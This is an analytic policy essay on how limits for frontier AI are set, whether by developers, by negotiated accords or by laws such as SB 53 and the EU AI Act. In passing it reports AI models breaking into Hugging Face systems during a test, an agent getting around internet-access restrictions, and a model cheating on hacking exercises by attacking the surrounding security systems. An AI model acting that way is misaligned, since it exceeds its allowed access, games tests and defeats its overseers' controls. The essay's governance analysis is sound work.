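On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lays out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it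 found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only a few. The company could have argued on that basis that Astra fell short of the threshold, but it treated Astra as having reached it.

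It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were adequate. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the rest, OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. In another test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm and planned to release Astra soon. Its advanced cyber functions would be open at first only to a small group of testers, and later to more people who defend computer systems.

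OpenAI published a definition of the dangerous capability but no figure for adequate protection. Outsiders could follow the argument that Astra had crossed the threshold, but they had to trust the company's judgement that a refusal rate of 91.5%, together with the other defences, was enough. The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI decided Astra was safe to release 25 days after the first announcement, although it held back some larger training runs for longer.

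In both cases the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the limit, so it acted as if it had. This is sensible when tests are unreliable, because otherwise a developer gains by testing badly. But companies do not always follow this rule. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the determination depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

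### Pauses without a threshold

Most of the other pauses in 2026 had little to do with thresholds. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any other model Critical, so the models that broke in were below the level at which its framework requires the strongest safeguards during development. OpenAI has since concluded that it needs to go beyond that framework.

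At first, Anthropic did not pause training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic considered its own safeguards enough to prevent the behaviour that might call for such a pause. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too.

In September OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company abandoned the affected model and would resume the paused work only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running more security tests. These conditions are clear, but OpenAI set them after the incident.

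Under a limit that OpenAI had set a month before the incident, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. A person acknowledged the alert, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run, partly because staff were confused about whether it should have stopped automatically. This looks like a breach of the 30-minute rule, if the alert was serious enough for the rule to apply. Outsiders know about it because OpenAI published the details.

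On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. He attributed the decision to wanting to meet "a higher standard of safety" rather than to any particular incident, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

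Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. This is closer to a real threshold than the six-week delay, because Anthropic set the trigger and length of the wait in advance. But Anthropic still decides which research counts as safety work, and that can be hard to separate from research that improves capabilities. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

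Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original start date for training and will not see when it actually begins. The best outside evidence for this voluntary safety measure was Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the commentary accepted that Anthropic had postponed something.

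### The case for letting developers choose

The best argument for letting developers set their own limits is that they know things nobody else does. OpenAI's staff could see which training jobs had access to the internet, which shared services might have weaknesses, and how Astra behaved in tests that no outsider had run. A regulator would have needed much of this information to write a sensible rule.

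Developers can also move quickly. OpenAI changed its security rules within a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra. A legislature would take months to do the same, and by then the company might be training a different model. But this speed matters less if a government sets the limit in advance and leaves the developer to respond when a model reaches it.

Limits that developers set for themselves may also encourage candour, because a company that controls the consequences is freer to announce that it may have crossed a limit. If OpenAI had expected a regulator to shut Astra down for a year, it would have had more reason to test less thoroughly or to find that the evidence fell just short. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and voluntarily reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for getting the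 best performance from its models, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin it had promised. But it also concluded that it needed more flexibility, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues more broadly that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. The spread of safety frameworks since 2023 fits this account. SaferAI's scores suggest that the effect has limits, since no company had come close to adopting everything its competitors already did.

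### Conflicts of interest and competition

Developers who set their own limits have a conflict of interest. A company that delays a model loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and the same company decides whether a delay is necessary and when it can end. This can affect even honest managers' decisions, because evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous enough to support several reasonable conclusions, and people tend to favour the one that lets them carry on.

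OpenAI read its own threshold strictly, against its commercial interest, and the record does not show companies simply ignoring their limits. But outsiders cannot tell how often companies read their thresholds loosely to suit their commercial interests, because a company can quietly decide that a model falls short of a threshold and publish little about why.

Competition makes the problem worse even for a company that wants to be careful. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI made a similar complaint on the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. A rival that skips monitoring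 on the scale OpenAI described in August can use the computing power for something else.

SaferAI's researchers found that several companies set limits on a model's risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose that each of five companies will release a model if it adds only slightly to the danger from the others' models. Each release can satisfy that rule while the total danger keeps rising, because every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

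It is less clear how much investors penalize a company for restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But it joined major stock indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy shares, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

### Self-chosen limits against the four tests

A limit can serve as a standard for both models and developers if it is tied to harm, others can measure it, and the developer sets it before seeing the result and cannot change it alone.

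| Limit | Fixed beforehand | Others can measure it | Tied to harm | Safe from change by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK | Yes | Yes, the benchmark is public | Weakly | No |
| xAI: answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Yes | No, xAI uses an internal set of questions | Fairly closely | No |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber capability | The capability, but not the safeguards | Partly, since some of the tests are internal | Closely | No |
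| Anthropic: doubled pace of AI progress | Yes, with a later clarification | Hardly, since the company withholds some forecasts | Indirectly | No |

The limit that outsiders can check most easily is the least related to danger. OpenAI's threshold concerns a plainly dangerous ability, breaking into a hardened browser, but outsiders can't easily check it. Confirming that a model has this ability takes expert testers and access to the model, which the company may not have released. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and some outside safety organisations test Astra, which would help if they could publish their findings.

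All four limits fail the last test, since each company can rewrite its own policy. A law can make that more expensive while still leaving the company to set the limit. According to SaferAI's researchers, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make promises that are easy to keep. xAI's December framework, written to comply with the California law, contained two numbers that a court could have checked, and its June framework contains neither. xAI has not said that the fines influenced this change, but a company that wanted to reduce its exposure to them would have made the same one.

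## Limits agreed by negotiation

Instead of setting its limits alone, a developer could agree on them with a government or with its competitors. Most experts seem to want some arrangement of this kind. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average, −1.43. Letting companies set them for now and governments later averaged −1.03, and letting governments alone set them averaged −0.42. Respondents generally wanted several groups to share responsibility for setting thresholds.

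The experts surveyed also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and governments can enforce (1.46). Most of them came from a network that advises the OECD, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Its results show what these experts prefer, which may differ from what works. Governments and companies in other industries have negotiated targets for decades, and many of those targets achieved little.

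### Why a negotiated target can change so little

The company usually knows much more than the government. It has a fair idea of what a safety improvement would cost and how much safety would improve without any agreement. The government has to rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

Suppose a developer's model answers 10% of dangerous requests. Improvements the developer has already planned for commercial reasons will lower this to 6% within two years. Reducing the rate further would cost extra.

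| Dangerous requests answered in two years | Extra cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| 6% | None |
| 5% | $10 million |
| 3% | $40 million |
| 1% | $150 million |

The government knows only the current figure, 10%. When the developer offers to reach 5%, ministers can announce that they have halved the problem. But the developer would have reached 6% without the agreement, so the agreement accounts for only one of the five percentage points of improvement.

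A threat of regulation can change this. Suppose ministers say they will pass a law requiring 1% if the talks fail. If the developer thinks such a law has a 5% chance of passing, the law's expected cost is 0.05 × $150 million, or $7.5 million. The developer would then refuse even the 5% target and hold out for one closer to 6%. If it thinks the chance is 40%, the expected cost is $60 million, and the developer would rather accept a 3% target for $40 million than risk the law.

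The government may still not get 3%. The developer can claim that 3% would cost $100 million, and a government that can't check this might settle for 5%. The threat determines the strictest limit the developer would accept, but how close the government gets to that limit depends on what it knows.

The threat of a law also has to last. Suppose the developer agrees to 3%, and then an election cuts the chance of a law from 40% to 5%. Keeping the promise would still cost $40 million, but the expected loss from breaking it would be only $7.5 million. Managers may keep their word anyway, out of conscience or concern for the company's reputation, but the agreement itself gives them little reason to.

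When several companies regulate themselves, each has an incentive to leave the work to the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the harm often falls on the whole industry, not just the companies responsible. A company that skimps on precautions therefore keeps all of the savings but suffers only part of the harm.

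### Cars, energy and chemicals

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 grams in 1995. The Commission could still legislate if the industry fell short. The target applied to the industry as a whole, so a manufacturer of heavy cars could leave the reductions to others without breaking a promise of its own.

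The average new car sold in the EU in 2008 emitted about 154 grams. The following year the EU replaced the agreement with a law that gave each manufacturer its own target. The targets averaged 130 grams and applied in full from 2015, with fines of up to €95 per excess gram for every car sold. By 2015 average emissions were about 120 grams. Emissions had fallen by roughly 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary approach and fell by nearly 5 grams a year afterwards.

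The law was probably only partly responsible, since the recession and changes to car taxes also encouraged people to buy smaller cars. The figures also come from laboratory tests, and the gap between those results and emissions on the road grew as the targets tightened. Even so, the comparison suggests that the carmakers could have cut emissions faster in the first decade than they did.

A British case separates the problem of information from the problem of weak threats. In 2001 the government began taxing the energy that businesses use, but it gave energy-intensive industries an 80% discount if they agreed to targets for energy use or emissions. In a 2014 study, the economists Ralf Martin, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner compared manufacturing plants that paid the full tax with plants that had the discount. Firms that sought the discount might already have differed from the rest, so the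 economists relied on differences in plants' eligibility for it.

The study found that the full tax cut plants' electricity use and energy intensity substantially compared with the discounted rate, with no significant effect on jobs, revenue or plant closures. These firms faced a tax that already existed, so the government's threat was highly credible. The most likely explanation is that officials did not know how much the firms could save and agreed to targets that were too easy.

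The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of companies negotiating mainly with one another. The industry's trade association set it up in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. All of the association's roughly 180 member companies had to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices.

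King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little these practices required of companies. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. Each company chose its own targets, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

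One of the statistical models King and Lenox published in 2000 showed members reducing pollution more slowly than other companies, and another showed no significant difference. The second model compared each plant before and after it joined or left, but few plants did either, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the 1990s, members' air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for other companies. This gap alone does not show that the programme worked, because the companies that joined differed from those that did not. To correct for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used circumstances at a company's other plants, such as strict federal rules on their emissions, which could influence whether the company joined but should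 not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied.

After this correction, members' plants had not reduced their pollution relative to comparable plants elsewhere. In some versions of the analysis they did 7–9% worse, which is more than a typical year's progress for the industry. The exact figures are uncertain because the number of employees is an imperfect measure of a plant's output. But the study shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can badly mislead people about a voluntary programme, even when its figures are accurate.

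Membership may also have made it harder to identify bad companies. King and Lenox argue that a common code can hide careless companies, because they can display the same badge as careful ones. An agreement that every AI developer can sign may likewise leave a government knowing less than before about which developers to worry about.

### Why INPO and FINRA have more power

Two other American bodies have a better reputation for self-regulation. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives hear about poor grades in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so operators pay more for a plant with a poor grade.

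The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, also backs INPO. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. Operators took the threat of closure seriously even though INPO rarely went to the regulator.

INPO had another advantage that AI companies would find hard to copy. Most of its founding members were regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. They also knew that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share that concern, but they compete for the same customers and staff, and their methods are valuable secrets.

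The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, relies more directly on the law. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join, and FINRA can fine a member or expel it, which effectively puts it out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. The industry funds FINRA and supplies much of its expertise, but brokers cannot simply leave if they dislike a rule.

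Both bodies can check what their members are doing without relying on the members' own reports, and both can make a poor result expensive. Responsible Care could do neither during the years these studies cover, although it introduced outside certification after 2002.

### What AI companies did with earlier promises

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, starting in July 2023. They included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

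The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best, at 83%, and Apple worst, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year later than the first group. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights, and some signatories mostly did not develop their own models. But nobody outside the companies can tell a secretive company from a negligent one, because the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done, including whether they did anything they would not have done without the commitments. The British government apparently could not answer that last question about its energy targets.

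The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more specific, and clear enough for outsiders to see which signatories had broken them. They eventually had 20 signatories. By late 2025, eight of these had still not published the safety framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company promised. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that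 this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor checks it independently. Fourth, a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, but it sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop or add safeguards. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that there are no technical standards for what auditors should test, no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance.

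Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text published in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but this is far from a threat to do so. Trump had told the United Nations that month that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The companies therefore had little reason to expect a stricter law if the talks failed.

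Some of the companies probably had to change little to keep their promises. Anthropic's policy already provided for outside review of some of its risk reports, so an auditor was less of a change for it than for a company with no such arrangement. The Accord may raise standards most at the companies that had done the least, but this will be hard to confirm without a record of what each company did before September.

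The Accord may have more legal force than its wording suggests. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks them. Such a case would be easier to bring against a company that never hired an auditor than against one whose controls were not "robust", the Accord's word.

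In early December the companies and the administration added dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

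These deadlines are an improvement because outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has met the first one. But they are deadlines for setting up a process, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all of them without changing any decision about a model.

### The proposed standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a more ambitious proposal in July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis wanted an American body to vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. The government would oversee it, and independent experts would staff it. Hassabis argued that the industry would have to provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs scarce talent and a lot of computing power.

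The idea had some support in government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering an agency like FINRA that would answer to the SEC, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. But Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the plan, and a draft executive order stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

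By late September the three companies were planning to set up the standards body without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body would write common rules on pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide who qualifies as an auditor. This could fill an important gap in the Accord by giving auditors a common standard to apply. The planners had not decided whether the body would also test models itself, which a federal centre already does with limited resources.

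The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, but they have so far left out what makes FINRA effective. No law would require a developer to join, no federal agency would approve the rules, and nobody has explained what would happen to a company that failed a test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless someone also requires the companies to fix the problems the testers find.

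The planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to join the first round of assessments. If those developers stay out, members will bear costs that their rivals avoid, which gives members a reason to keep the standards low. But if the standards become a condition of doing business, smaller companies will have to follow rules that three large competitors wrote. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. His objection is partly self-interested, but a public agency has to approve FINRA's rules to guard against this problem, and the current plan has no equivalent safeguard.

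### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a first limit that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He suggested defining the limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers record the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, p, and then average over all N tokens in the passage:

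log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to below 0.8 for recent models. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 45%. New abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared during this seemingly modest gain. Pachocki expects further major changes at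 a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, according to kv.by's *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ*.

Perplexity is appealing because it tracks general ability, so nobody has to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. Developers also measure something like it throughout training, so they would know when they were approaching a limit. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms, at least those that improve a model's predictions.

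Scores from different companies are hard to compare, however. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage of 1,000 characters, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to −200 for both. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens scores 0.8, while one that uses longer tokens and needs only 200 scores 1.0 and looks much weaker. Testers can solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead.

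The choice of text is a bigger problem. Computer code is generally easier to predict than poetry, and companies use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data. They could agree on a common test set, but they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data, since a model can predict a memorised passage very well. Microsoft's head of AI has said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki also acknowledges the difficulty, but believes companies could find comparable measures if they were willing to be open.

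A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses much of what makes recent models capable. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the problems that Pachocki himself raised. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which developers first train it to do. They then train it to reason through problems step by step, which can greatly improve its abilities without changing its perplexity. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ widely in ability if one answers at once and the other works on a problem for hours. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its systems more capable in this way.

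Nobody knows how low the score can go, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.6. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 would then remove about 5% of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. Small differences in score would matter most at the levels where developers would want to set a limit, so measurement errors would matter more there too.

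OpenAI has since said that it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help catch gains from reasoning. Developers would then also have to agree on those evaluations, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting any shared standard will take some judgement. It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model. As IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out, the original proposal did not define the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, though Pachocki mentioned a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning as one possibility. He did not propose a number for the first limit.

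OpenAI has published years of its own scores, something negotiators in other industries rarely do. Rivals and governments can use them to estimate how its scores would change without an agreement. If OpenAI later offered a limit that it was not due to reach for several years, they could see that the concession was empty. If other developers published comparable figures, bargaining over a limit would be much less one-sided than it was over British energy use.

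### Competition law

Agreements between rivals can also be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, and an agreement to hold back better AI models could look like such a restriction. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now known. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

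The suit may be weak because the leaders had so far made only public statements, but it shows companies what they might face if they signed an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as an attempt to protect the companies' market position.

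Agreeing on a common method for testing models is probably safer under antitrust law than agreeing on a limit on perplexity. A common method leaves each company free to compete, and industries often agree on technical standards. With a shared limit, each company would be promising its rivals not to improve its product beyond a certain point. Penalties for breaking an agreement raise the antitrust risk further. King and Lenox observe that antitrust rules often restrict how far an industry can punish members who break a collective agreement, which helps to explain why the chemical companies relied on persuasion.

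Evidence from other industries suggests that an agreement needs penalties to work, but competing AI companies may not be able to impose them without legal authority. Congress could provide that authority, either by giving a body like FINRA a legal basis or by passing a law of the kind Amodei has since proposed. The EU's code of practice for AI developers is different because a law already backed it when companies helped to shape it.

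### Negotiated limits against the four tests

Negotiation helps most with the requirement that a developer cannot change its own limit. No single carmaker could rewrite the 1998 target, whereas xAI could drop its numerical limits just by publishing a new framework. If AI companies agreed on a shared perplexity limit, none of them could change it alone. But they could still relax it together, and they would be most tempted to do so if they all approached it at about the same time. OpenAI already describes the limits it wants as "evolving", to reflect growing confidence in safety techniques. Changing limits for this reason is reasonable if someone other than the developers decides when the confidence is justified.

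Developers could agree on a shared limit before anyone reached it, and OpenAI's published scores would help them choose a level that no existing model had passed. They would also have to agree in advance on the conditions for exceeding it. If they set the limit now and left the monitoring milestone for later, they would be deciding what monitoring was "good enough" when they most wanted to continue.

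Outsiders could do the measuring, but a testing body would need a secret set of texts and access to unreleased models, including versions from before they are trained to reason. The Accord's first deadlines are much easier to check, but they cover only whether a company has set up the controls it promised, and a company that hires its auditor on time can still release a dangerous model.

The link to harm is weak in both cases. Perplexity measures general ability, and a model with a low score could have good safeguards or none. The Accord at least names some of the dangers, but it does not define an unacceptable level for any of them.

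A developer could also leave such an agreement easily. A brokerage firm that left FINRA would lose most of its business, and a nuclear operator that fell out with INPO would still have to deal with its insurer and the regulator. A developer that abandoned the Accord or a shared limit on perplexity would face bad publicity and perhaps a complaint from the FTC, and its competitors would have a new reason to leave too.

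## Limits set by governments

A government can limit AI by deciding which developers a law covers, by requiring those developers to set limits and keep to them, or by setting the limit itself. European and American laws mostly do the first two. China has set its own pass mark for chatbots, and in June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market without publishing a pass mark.

### Which developers the law covers

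The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds based on training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the law's main duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A model above either threshold may be safe, but its developer must still assess its risks and report the findings.

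Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, explained why compute appeals to regulators. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to define and check, and a model near the threshold costs so much to train that small companies fall outside the law. But they doubted that compute would work by itself for long, partly because developers would have a reason to count it in ways that kept their models under the threshold. Some American bank customers similarly split a large payment into several smaller ones because banks must report transactions above $10,000.

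Better training methods weaken a compute threshold even if everyone counts their compute honestly. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 7 × 10²⁵ in 2026, below California's threshold, and about 7 × 10²⁴ in 2028, below Europe's. It would have the same dangerous abilities, and more people could afford to build it.

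Developers also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, running many copies or connecting it to other software. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a growing share of capability and risk comes from these methods. Both laws count later rounds of training, such as reinforcement learning, but neither counts the computation a model uses while working on a customer's task.

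Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large AI companies instead of particular models, as it already does in American finance and insurance. California's revenue test is a step in that direction, but a small company could build something dangerous on top of a freely available model and stay outside the law's main requirements.

The EU can correct its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can change the number unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that they should not apply. California's legislature has to pass a new law to change its threshold, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make its threshold of 10²⁶ even harder to change.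 According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a replacement, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it.

### Laws that hold developers to their own limits

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it tests whether a model has reached one, and what it does if so. It must follow the framework and may not make misleading statements about whether it has. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law has companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

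New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

These laws give a regulator little power over a company whose threshold is too lax. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model makes an amateur ten times as likely to produce a dangerous virus, but most experts would want them once the chance doubles. A model that makes success five times as likely would not trigger the safeguards. California's attorney general could sue the company for skipping the test or lying about the result, but not for setting the threshold too high.

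The EU gives its regulator more to check. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers for each major danger, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current capabilities. The company also writes the criteria for acceptable risk at each tier, includes a safety margin, and may not go ahead if the risk fails them.

The company still chooses the limit, but the AI Act separately requires it to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission can argue that a company's tiers are too lax to meet that requirement. It can demand documents, test the model and, in serious cases, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or €600 million for a company with revenue of €20 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

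Companies have responded to these laws by writing separate documents for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover its obligations in California and Europe. It still bases its internal decisions on its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical cybersecurity level that Astra reached and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has also written a compliance framework alongside its main policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* cites this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

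A company that wants to experiment with stricter rules has good reason not to make each experiment legally binding. But a regulator may then be unable to act when the company breaks one of its more ambitious promises.

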